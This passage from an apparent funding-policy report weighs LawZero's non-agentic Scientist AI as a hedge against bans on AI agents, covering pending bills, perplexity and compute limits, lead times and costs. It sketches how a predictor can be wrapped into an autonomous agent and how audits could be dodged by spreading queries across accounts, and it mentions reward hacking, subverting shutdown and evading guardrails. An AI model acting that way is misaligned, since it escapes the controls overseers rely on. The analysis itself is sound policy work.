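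Researchers could run a less expensive test before training a full Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing language model with contextualized data and the new training objective. The full safety argument would not apply to the adapted model, because the original may already have learned human-like goals. But if the adapted model gave more accurate probabilities than the original on questions whose answers later became known, that would be direct evidence that the method can improve on the fallback.

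### Where Scientist AI could beat the fallback

| Candidate | Usefulness | Safety | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models without tools | Broad, but people must carry out every step | Cannot act directly, but may flatter users or have hidden goals | Widely available |
| Narrow models | High in one field, little outside it | Limited knowledge restricts possible harm | Already in use |
| Bounded services | Broad if people combine them well | Limits on time and resources, but some services may pursue goals | Parts exist; combining them takes engineering |
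| Scientist AI | Potentially broad for forecasts and explanations | Most detailed safety argument, but key conditions untested | Theory and small-scale tests of related methods |

Chat models are the best replacement for agents in most office work. A person who wants a letter, a summary or a short program can usually judge the result, so a well-calibrated probability would add little. Scientist AI has a better chance of beating chat models where mistakes are costly and users cannot easily check an answer, as in choosing which drugs to test.

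Suppose the hospital laboratory can test ten drugs a year and 10% of the fallback's suggestions succeed, which gives one success a year. If Scientist AI raised the rate to 15%, the research would add 0.5 successes a year. But if the laboratory could already reach 14% by combining a chat model with narrow models, the research would add only 0.1.

The gain could be much larger if regulators stopped trusting chat models for such decisions. If the laboratory's staff had only a 5% success rate without AI, a Scientist AI that regulators accepted would add one success a year. Regulators probably wouldn't accept it based only on a safety bound that depends on two unmeasured quantities.

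## Which restrictions would also stop non-agentic AI

Non-agentic AI fails as a hedge if restrictions on agents also stop it. Limits on autonomy would leave a non-agentic predictor lawful, but limits on a model's capabilities or training compute could stop predictors along with agents. If governments imposed a broad restriction on agents, there is perhaps a 70% chance that people could still lawfully use a purpose-built predictor.

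### Limits on autonomy and the conversion problem

A predictor takes no actions on its own, so it would remain legal under even the strictest limit on autonomy. But people can easily build an agent around one.

Suppose the law bans agents but allows predictors, and somebody still wants an agent to find a drug for lung scarring. They could write a short program that works as follows.

1. It stores the goal, such as finding a drug that reduces scarring in mice by December, and a record of everything done so far.
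2. It lists possible next actions, perhaps with help from a chat model.
3. For each action, it asks the predictor how likely the goal would be if the program took that action now.
4. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
5. It adds the result to the record and returns to step 2.

In the first round, the predictor might give 12% for reading more papers, 15% for ordering a compound and 18% for booking time at a contract laboratory. The program books the laboratory, records the date and queries the predictor again. The predictor is unchanged and still has no goals, because the goal is in the program.

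Anyone who ran a predictor that had been converted into an autonomous agent would break the ban on such agents. The agent would also need a way to spend money and contact outside companies, and a rule on permissions could block both. The predictor itself therefore stays lawful under a limit on autonomy, but the possibility of converting it makes the limit harder to enforce.

### Would regulators limit strong predictors as well?

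Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons to expect people to turn predictors into agents. Agents are more useful, because nobody has to read each answer and act on it, and companies that use them will tend to beat companies that don't. Agents may also become better at prediction. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem should learn faster than one that takes whatever people give it.

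If Gwern is right, a government that banned agents but allowed strong predictors would face constant evasion and might decide to limit the predictors too. This inference is plausible, though it goes beyond the essay, which is about usefulness and competition. However, chat models are even easier to turn into agents, because they can propose actions as well as rate them. A government that allowed chat models would therefore gain little by banning predictors unless the predictors were much more capable.

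Governments also allow many products that people can turn into something dangerous. The European Union restricts sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate to the general public because it can be made into explosives, but farmers can still buy it as fertilizer. Similar rules could keep a predictor legal.

Developers could control access by running the predictor on their own servers and admitting only users they have checked. This works until somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights.

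Auditors could check the record of questions for signs that someone has turned a predictor into an agent. A program that compares 20 actions at each of 200 steps asks 4,000 closely related questions, perhaps within an hour, while a researcher might ask 50 in a day. But a careful user could avoid detection by spreading the questions over many accounts. Blocking all questions about what to do next would be a poor solution, because choosing the next experiment is one of the main uses a laboratory would have for a predictor.

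Legislators could also exempt systems that only return answers, provided their developers control access and accept audits. Legislators would need to decide whether ordinary chat models qualify. If they do, the exemption would give the predictor no legal advantage over them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill on September 23, 2026. It is a good test because it is so strict. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

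The sponsors' statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as either an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or an AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The first definition does not depend on agency. A predictor that gave better answers than people in medicine, law, engineering and most other subjects would be superintelligent even if it only returned probabilities, while one that was excellent at pharmacology but mediocre elsewhere would not. The best chat models already outperform most people in many subjects, so the non-agentic fallback might be unlawful too if courts compared it with ordinary people rather than experts.

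A predictor is easier to defend under the second definition. The Los Angeles Times describes it as covering systems able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment, and a predictor cannot execute anything. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, extends the first definition to any system that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level performance. If courts treated the program described above as an easy modification, a predictor's lack of autonomy would not protect it.

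The bill also targets "precursor" traits, which fall short of superintelligence. Two of the dangerous capabilities its sponsors mention, subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, mainly concern agents. A predictor without tools could do neither. Two others, developing biochemical weapons and developing new AI in place of humans, depend more on knowledge than on autonomy. A predictor that can identify toxic doses for a hospital must encode some information about poisons. Its guardrail could withhold dangerous answers, but a regulator might judge the underlying model without it.

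The pause could be a bigger obstacle than the definitions. If a large Scientist AI counted as advanced AI, its developers would have to stop work until the new department was running, even if the system had no goals. They might then be among the first to win approval, but only if the department's reviewers accepted their argument that it was safe.

### A limit on prediction itself

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

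Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it has not seen before. Developers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign:

Log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

Lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% probability would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, equivalent to a probability of 37% for each correct token. The model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, equivalent to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

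A limit on perplexity is poorly suited to a system designed only to predict. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in intermediate steps, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Developers of chat models and agents could therefore keep improving them after reaching the limit. Scientist AI's developers would have fewer options, because they avoid training that rewards a system for the consequences of its answers.

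Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made a related objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in this one. It misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, and it is easy to manipulate. It would also encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

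The figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had a log-perplexity of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, with a log-perplexity of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit on its own would hold back prediction and leave developers free to make models better at pursuing goals.

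It is also unclear how the limit would apply to Scientist AI, which estimates whether statements are true and doesn't primarily predict the next token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but warn that companies could evade it. In their simplest example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that sometimes appears. They ask whether training for some goal other than next-token prediction would count as evasion. Scientist AI's developers would have an honest reason to train that way, but an auditor might still suspect them. One solution would be to test the predictor on next-token prediction, which Bengio and colleagues argue it could do in principle.

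The limit would probably not affect Scientist AI for the next few years. A first limit would lie beyond today's best models, and LawZero is far from matching those. The proposed standard would also be voluntary for developers. The criteria for passing a limit might favour a predictor. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for moving past the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model. A predictor that lists the statements behind each estimate, and gives each statement a probability, could do well on such a test if those statements reflected its real reasoning.

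### Caps on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments can measure it more easily than they can measure intelligence, and developers can estimate it before training starts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) found that efforts to regulate advanced AI largely assumed that progress would come from larger training runs.

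A cap on training scale would apply to predictors and agents alike. Bengio himself signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. If governments had enforced that pause on everyone, it would also have stopped the training of a large Scientist AI.

The effect of a cap depends on where governments set it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token of training data. A network with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^25 operations, below a cap of 10^26. But if Scientist AI's method took three times as much computing for a network of the same size, the total would be 1.8 × 10^26, above the cap. Its developers could comply by shrinking the network to about 280 billion parameters.

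A cap of 10^26 would be fairly generous. According to Kaplan's figures in IT之家, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, and many with far less. A cap of 10^24 would be much more restrictive, although it would reduce quality by less than it reduced computing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last one. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer who has to halve the computing in a training run loses about a third of a step.

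A fixed cap on computing also becomes looser as methods improve. A METR staff member quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity a better basis for limits than computing alone, because much of AI's recent acceleration comes from using computing more efficiently. Those gains would help predictors too. But Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* points out that training techniques differ in how much capability they yield for a given amount of computing. A cap would favour whichever technique yielded the most, and nobody knows whether Scientist AI's training technique would compare well.

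Existing chat models would probably remain lawful under a cap on new training, while a Scientist AI trained from scratch would have to acquire all of its abilities under the cap. An exemption for non-agentic training could remove this disadvantage, but inspectors would need to read the training program to confirm that a run qualified, since they could not determine what kind of system the run was producing by counting operations.

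Governments could also limit the supply of computing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. A predictor would remain lawful under such a moratorium, but its developers would have to compete with much richer companies for existing data centres.

### Limits on AI that improves AI

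Casar says the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* defines as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A predictor could help with such work. For example, an engineer might ask it which of ten network designs would perform best, and good answers could save months of experiments. But this wouldn't meet the definition as long as the engineer asks the questions and builds the network, because that is human input.

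A stricter rule might forbid any use of a new model to develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for such research, and that it wants Congress to make all leading laboratories wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. A hospital could still ask a predictor about lung drugs during the wait, since the rule restricts only the model's use in developing more capable models.

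Limits on research methods could do more damage. Larsen and colleagues want to combine a perplexity limit with a limit on improvements to pretraining algorithms, so that companies don't accumulate discoveries and exploit them all at once when the limit ends. Scientist AI depends on a new way of training a model from the start, so such a limit might forbid its development even if the finished predictor broke no rule. LawZero could argue that its work is safety research. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself where safety research ends and capability research begins, and a regulator would find the two especially hard to separate for a method meant to be both safe and highly capable.

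### A complete halt

The international halt that Scher and colleagues propose would be partial. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and tracked AI chips to check compliance. People would keep access to safe, current AI applications, but research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify would be illegal.

The legality of Scientist AI would depend largely on when its developers finished it. A predictor already in use with a good safety record would have a strong claim to count as a current, safe application. One that still needed a large training run would be unlawful, because the limit on scale makes no exception for systems without goals. Developers might instead adapt an existing model with a little further training, which could stay within the limit on scale but still count as forbidden research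 if it made the model much more capable.

A government could go further and shut down every general-purpose model, including those already in use. That would ban predictors as well as agents, and only narrow scientific models would have much chance of remaining legal. The June suspension had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since people who only wanted to ask the two models questions also lost access.

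### The chance that a predictor stays lawful

Many of the rules that could stop non-agentic predictors, such as a perplexity limit, a compute cap or a halt to new training, could still leave today's agents in use. A hospital that kept its agent would not need a predictor to replace it.

Suppose a restriction broad enough to rule out agents has a 60% chance of limiting only autonomy, a 30% chance of also limiting capability or training, and a 10% chance of shutting down all advanced AI. A predictor might have a 90% chance of staying legal in the first case, 45% in the second and 10% in the third. Its overall chance of staying legal would then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 68.5%.

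The 60% is the most debatable number. A disaster caused by agents would give governments a reason to restrict autonomy specifically, and they would want to keep other uses of AI. But US officials acted against whole models in June, and the strictest bill in Congress defines its target mainly by capability. If the three forms had chances of 30%, 50% and 20% instead, the result would be about 52%. With 80%, 15% and 5%, it would be 79%.

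In the earlier example, the research brought 34 units of benefit under a broad restriction. If that number assumed the predictor would be lawful, it should fall to about 23, which lowers the contribution to the hedging value at a 7% chance of restriction from 2.4 units to 1.6. Partial restrictions mostly concern sectors and permissions, so the predictor would nearly always be lawful under them, and its benefit needs little or no discount.

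The table below applies each rule to the finished system and to any training it still needs. "Adapted" means a version of Scientist AI made from an existing language model, and "new" means one trained from scratch at the scale of today's leading models.

| Rule | Chat models without tools | Narrow models | Bounded services | Scientist AI, adapted | Scientist AI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on autonomy | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful if a program links them | Permitted | Permitted |
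| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, during the pause | Doubtful | Permitted | Doubtful | Doubtful | Barred |
| The same Act, after the pause | Doubtful | Permitted | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Perplexity limit beyond today's models | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful |
| Compute cap of 10^26 operations | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful |
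| Compute cap of 10^24 operations on new training | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful | Barred |
| Ban on AI that improves AI without human input | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful if a program links them | Permitted | Permitted |
| Halt to large training runs and dangerous research | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful | Barred |
| Shutdown of all general-purpose AI | Barred | Doubtful | Doubtful | Barred | Barred |

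## How long non-agentic systems take to become usable

A predictor that remains legal under a restriction is useful only once people can rely on it. As of December 2026, a version of LawZero's Scientist AI adapted from an existing language model might need about two more years to become reliable enough to use. A version trained from scratch at the scale of today's leading models might need about four, if someone funds the training. Both figures are rough judgements, because LawZero has published a detailed theory but no trained Predictor.

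### The stages of lead time

Lead time has six stages. Researchers develop a theory, build a small prototype and train a full-sized system. Testers then evaluate it, users or regulators approve it, and organizations integrate it into their work. For the hospital laboratory, evaluation means checking how often the predictor's drug forecasts come true. Approval means that the hospital, and perhaps a regulator, accepts those forecasts as grounds for choosing which drugs to test. Integration means connecting the predictor to the laboratory's records and teaching staff to ask it useful questions.

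Some of this work can be done in parallel. Engineers can write the software that separates claims from facts while mathematicians improve the proofs. Testers can prepare their questions during training, and a regulator can use the prototype to decide what evidence to ask for. But nobody can measure the final model's accuracy until it is trained, and a careful regulator will not approve it without those measurements.

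Money shortens the prototype and training stages most. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that more computing power and more engineers would speed up LawZero's work. Theory depends less on money, and Bengio attributed his growing optimism mainly to about eight months of his own mathematical work.

Evaluating a predictor takes time partly because testers have to wait for outcomes. Suppose they want to know whether drugs that the predictor gives a 30% chance of success succeed between 25% and 35% of the time. They need about 320 such forecasts for the usual 95% confidence. A laboratory that tests ten drugs a year would take 32 years, even if every drug received that rating. A funder could pay 100 laboratories to share the work and finish in about four months, but more money would not shorten a twelve-week trial. Testers could save time by using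 trials that have already finished, as long as they ended after the cut-off date of the predictor's training data.

Approval may be the hardest stage to speed up. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses related to AI. Andrew Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that people trust bridges because engineers, inspectors and professional bodies vouch for them, and that AI has no equivalent yet. Funders cannot quickly create an inspection system, even if they pay for trials. Utah's acne pilot loosens its checks in steps over a year, which suggests a plausible pace for a single product.

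The table gives rough estimates in years from December 2026. Each figure includes only the time a stage adds to the schedule, excluding overlap with other stages.

| Stage | Adapted model | New model | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0, continues during later stages | 0, continues during later stages | A little |
| Small prototype | 0.5 | 1 | Yes, by hiring engineers |
| Training at scale | 0.25 | 1 | Yes, by buying computing |
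| Evaluation | 0.5 | 1 | Partly, since real outcomes take time |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.5 | A little |
| Integration | 0.25 | 0.5 | Partly |
| Total | 2 | 4 | |

### LawZero's progress so far

Bengio began the work that became LawZero in spring 2024, according to Patriquin. The organization launched in June 2025 with nearly $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, TRT World reported. A grant from the Gates Foundation took the total above $35 million that August, LawZero (2025) announced. Philanthropic funding was still about $35 million in April 2026.

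Governments then offered much more, though slowly. A February declaration by Canada and Germany identified LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister said that month the federal government had signed a letter of intent to back the organization. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment of up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million.

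The governments thus took seven months to move from a declaration to a commitment, and the words "up to" mean the final sum may be smaller. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the plans include more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero still has to set up. In the meantime, it can use computing donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA. LawZero (2026) announced the donation in July without giving its size, and said it would help train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI.

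LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, told Patriquin that he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 in later years.

The published research has grown more slowly than the budget. The theory paper came out in July 2026, more than two years after Bengio started. In November, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, the study of whether language models detect disturbances to their internal activity. It tested existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The page listed no trained Predictor and no benchmark results for one.

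In April, Bengio described two kinds of prototype. For the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size, trained on the same data. Models this small are affordable to train. By the earlier rule of thumb, training a network with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, 1/500 of what the network with 500 billion parameters in the earlier example needs.

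The second kind is the adapted model. LawZero would prefer to start from a large model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning and train it further, measuring deception at intervals. It hopes that deception would fall during training without a loss of ability. The result would be far more capable than the small models and closer to something people could use.

Bengio gave no delivery date for either. He said the approach would not take a decade and that LawZero needed to accelerate its engineering in "the coming year or two". A convincing prototype by early 2028 would fit those remarks, but they express only an ambition.

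### The cost of a full-scale model

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions of dollars. If it cost $2 billion, the whole Canadian and German commitment would cover about a tenth, with nothing left for salaries. At $200,000 a year per employee, a staff of 300 would cost $60 million a year and use up the commitment in less than four years.

He expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it changes only the training objective and how developers present the data. Nobody has tested this at scale. Since the launch, he has planned to demonstrate the method cheaply and then persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for a full-sized version. The table's one-year estimate for training a new model therefore assumes that he persuades them quickly, which could easily take longer than the training.

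The guardrail might avoid this expense, though Bengio's statements leave some doubt. At the launch he said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In April 2026 he said that it would need less computing power than a full model because it specializes in predicting harm. Both statements can be true only if a specialized model can recognize harm as well as a much larger general model. If it cannot, LawZero's short-term product must also be trained at the scale of the leading models, and its lead time is closer to four years than two.

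Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested that even a less intelligent guardrail could be useful as an independent judge, since a model checking a copy of itself may share the copy's motives. This is a good reason to deploy such a guardrail early, but a capable agent might still find ways around it.

In a summary of the episode, Wiblin also reports the broader criticism that leading models improve so fast and cost so much to match that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. A restriction on agents would weaken this objection but not remove it, because the fallback is largely chat models from the same leading companies, which would probably keep improving while LawZero developed Scientist AI.

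### The move to shorter-term goals

In a November 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that LawZero had shifted its research towards goals that could have an effect sooner. The Hugging Face breach and the hacking abilities of Mythos had led him to expect AI to go wrong earlier. LawZero's new aim is to show that a different way of training AI need not lead to reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide it.

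This change will probably make an adapted model available sooner, but it may delay the model trained from scratch, which has the stronger safety argument. It could also produce something other than a predictor. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the organization saw several ways people might eventually use its work. For example, companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, could build the method into their own models.

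LawZero is also working on agents. Bengio said in April that the next step after the guardrail was an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees as the Predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a direction of current research. Such an agent might be very valuable while agents are legal, but a ban on autonomous agents would cover it too unless the law made an exception. Anyone funding LawZero as a hedge should therefore ask how much of a grant would go to the non-agentic Predictor and its evaluation.

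### How many years preparation gains

The value of a shorter lead time depends on how long a restriction lasts. Suppose it lasts D years. Without the research, a reliable predictor would be ready r0 years after the restriction begins, and with the research it would be ready after r1 years. Then:

Years gained = max(0, D − r1) − max(0, D − r0)

Here max(0, x) is the larger of zero and x. The first term is how long people can use the predictor during the restriction if the research has gone ahead, and the second is how long they could use it without the research.

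Take r0 = 4, the full schedule for a new model, and r1 = 1, which would mean that only approval and integration remained.

| Length of restriction (D) | Years of use with the research | Years of use without it | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 19 | 16 | 3 |

A six-month restriction would end before anyone could use the predictor. In a 20-year restriction, the research would give people only three extra years with a predictor, because they would have had one from the fourth year without it. The gain can never exceed r0 − r1, however long the restriction. A crash programme after a ban would lower r0 and shrink the gain further.

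In the six-month restriction, finishing the last year of work, which lowers r1 from 1 to 0, would add half a year of use, while the three years of work before it add nothing. In the 20-year restriction, the first three years of work add three years of use and the last year adds one. Research is therefore a useful hedge against long suspensions, but a short one calls for finished products. Only a system already in daily use could have helped during the June 2026 suspension, which lasted 18 days.

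The value of r1 also depends on when the restriction begins. If a new model needs four years of work and the restriction begins in three years, r1 is 1. If it begins in one year, r1 is 3, and a three-year restriction yields no gain.

As with severity, a funder should not plan for the average length of a restriction. Suppose a restriction has an 80% chance of lasting six months and a 20% chance of lasting ten and a half years. The average of two and a half years would suggest a gain of 1.5 years. But the expected gain is 0.6 years, because the long restriction contributes a 20% chance of gaining three years and the short one contributes nothing.

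The funder calculates the research's benefit by multiplying the years gained by how much better the predictor is than the fallback in each year. In the earlier example, the research brought 34 units of benefit under a broad restriction. If that assumed a gain of three years, the research would bring about 11 units under a two-year restriction, which gains only one year.

For a new grant, r0 should describe what would happen if LawZero existed but the grant were not made. If a further $10 million made the predictor usable a tenth of a year earlier, the grant would add at most about five weeks of use, even under a very long restriction.

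### Signs of false readiness

A safety proof can make a system seem closer to being usable than it is. The theorem Bengio and colleagues proved in July applies to a Predictor that meets a list of conditions, and LawZero has not published a system that meets them. News coverage can blur the difference between the design and a working system. Patriquin, for example, writes that Scientist AI "isn't prone to sycophancy", which describes the design's purpose, not a test result. A proof about models trained from scratch can also mislead when it is cited in support of an adapted model.

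Small demonstrations can also mislead because users will compare a Predictor with the best system they can get, even though a chat model of the same size is a fair test of the method. Suppose 8% of the drugs a small Predictor recommends succeed, against 5% for a same-sized chat model. The method would look excellent, but a laboratory whose current chat model already reaches 10% would have no reason to switch.

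Bengio said LawZero's experiments had found that most open models' benchmark scores fell after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A Scientist AI adapted from one of these models could therefore score worse than the original without having lost any real ability. One remedy is to give a second copy of the original the same amount of further training on ordinary text, then test both that copy and the Scientist AI on unpublished questions.

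A predictor can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If 10% of candidate drugs succeed, a system that gives every drug a 10% chance is right on average but doesn't help a laboratory choose among them. Bengio accepts that Scientist AI may give uncertain answers where it has too little information, and prefers this to false confidence. That is sensible for a guardrail, which can reject an action when the answer is uncertain. A laboratory also needs predictions that distinguish the drugs more likely to succeed from the rest.

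The most convincing evidence would be a trial in which laboratories that used the predictor to choose real experiments had more successes than similar laboratories using the best chat models. To detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15%, the trial would need nearly 700 drugs in each group, or about 70 laboratories per group for a year. A funder could pay for a trial that large, but few developers will run one unless a funder asks for it.

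A funder who mistakes a demonstration for a finished product can badly overestimate the years gained. For example, the funder might set r1 at 0 when it is really 3. If r0 is 4 and the restriction lasts three years, the funder would expect three extra years of use and get none.

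## Whether the work can wait until restrictions arrive

Because a restriction on agents may never come, it makes sense for a funder to delay the most expensive step, training a predictor at full scale, until a restriction is in force or close. Waiting is a poor plan for theory, small prototypes and tests, which cost far less, take years, and increasingly rely on AI agents that a restriction might remove.

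The argument for deferral has four premises.

1. Restrictions give notice, so the funder will see one coming.
2. Money and talent will then move quickly.
3. Later research will be cheaper, because AI will help with it.
4. Little is lost in the meantime.

### The break-even

Suppose preparing now costs 100 units for certain. Waiting costs 300, because a rushed programme has to hire staff and buy computing at short notice, but the funder pays this only if a restriction comes. If the probability of one is 0.1, waiting costs 30 on average and saves 70. It also loses three years of use with probability 0.1, or 0.3 years on average. Preparing is therefore better if a year of use is worth more than 70 / 0.3, or about 233 units. In general:

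Break-even value of a year = (cost now − p × cost later) / (p × years lost)

A year of use is worth only the value the predictor adds over the fallback. If a unit is $1 million, the predictor has to add $233 million a year, slightly more than the $200 million that 50,000 companies might gain from better cash forecasts in the earlier example.

The calculation ignores discounting, which would favour waiting. It also ignores the research's benefits in worlds without a restriction, which would favour preparing. If those benefits were an expected 30 units, the break-even would fall to 133.

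| Change to the example | Probability | Cost later | Years lost | Break-even value of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 300 | 3 | 233 |
| Restriction very unlikely | 0.02 | 300 | 3 | 1,567 |
| Restriction somewhat less likely | 0.07 | 300 | 3 | 376 |
| Restriction more likely | 0.2 | 300 | 3 | 67 |
| Later research costs half as much | 0.1 | 150 | 3 | 283 |
| Later research is free | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 333 |
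| Later research loses only one year | 0.1 | 300 | 1 | 700 |

Even if later research were free, the break-even would rise by less than half, because the funder pays for late research in only one case in ten. Faster research matters much more, since cutting the delay from three years to one triples the break-even. The best argument for waiting is therefore that AI will shorten the delay caused by starting late.

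### How much notice a restriction gives

Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice of the June suspension, and California acted against Waymo within a week. An international agreement would take longer, and Asia Society expects one to two years or more.

An adapted Scientist AI takes about two years to develop and a new one about four. Only a long negotiation over restrictions would give a funder enough notice, and only for the adapted model. A broad restriction is most likely to follow a crisis, which would give the least warning. The first premise is therefore weak unless the funder is willing to act on early signs, most of which will be false alarms.

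### How quickly money and people move

The second premise has better support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who changed projects, and growth sped up significantly after the Hugging Face breach. People would probably move even faster under a broad restriction, because many engineers who build agents would suddenly need other work.

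Governments are slower. Canada and Germany took seven months to get from a declaration to a funding commitment for LawZero, though they were not responding to an emergency.

New staff also cannot do every step at once, because some work consists of stages that people must finish in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this serial depth. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he gives it as a reason to start early but is less certain of it than of the other factors. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. That is about the lead time of an adapted model, so a late start could use up most of a short restriction.

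### What AI does to later research

Evidence for the third premise has grown much stronger in 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR estimated AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Few people predicted such a large speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

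Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

AI is making research faster, but not necessarily cheaper. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices outside customers pay, or $600,000 over 250 working days. If a researcher who costs $200,000 a year became twice as productive by using that much AI, each piece of work would take half as long and cost twice as much. The price of a given level of AI ability may fall, but a funder who waits should expect to gain mainly in speed.

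Agents help much more with some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In July, METR tested the cost by having six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models were cheaper than people only for budgets of up to $3,300, and that some made no real progress. Anthropic has since trained three stronger models for internal use, so those results are already dated.

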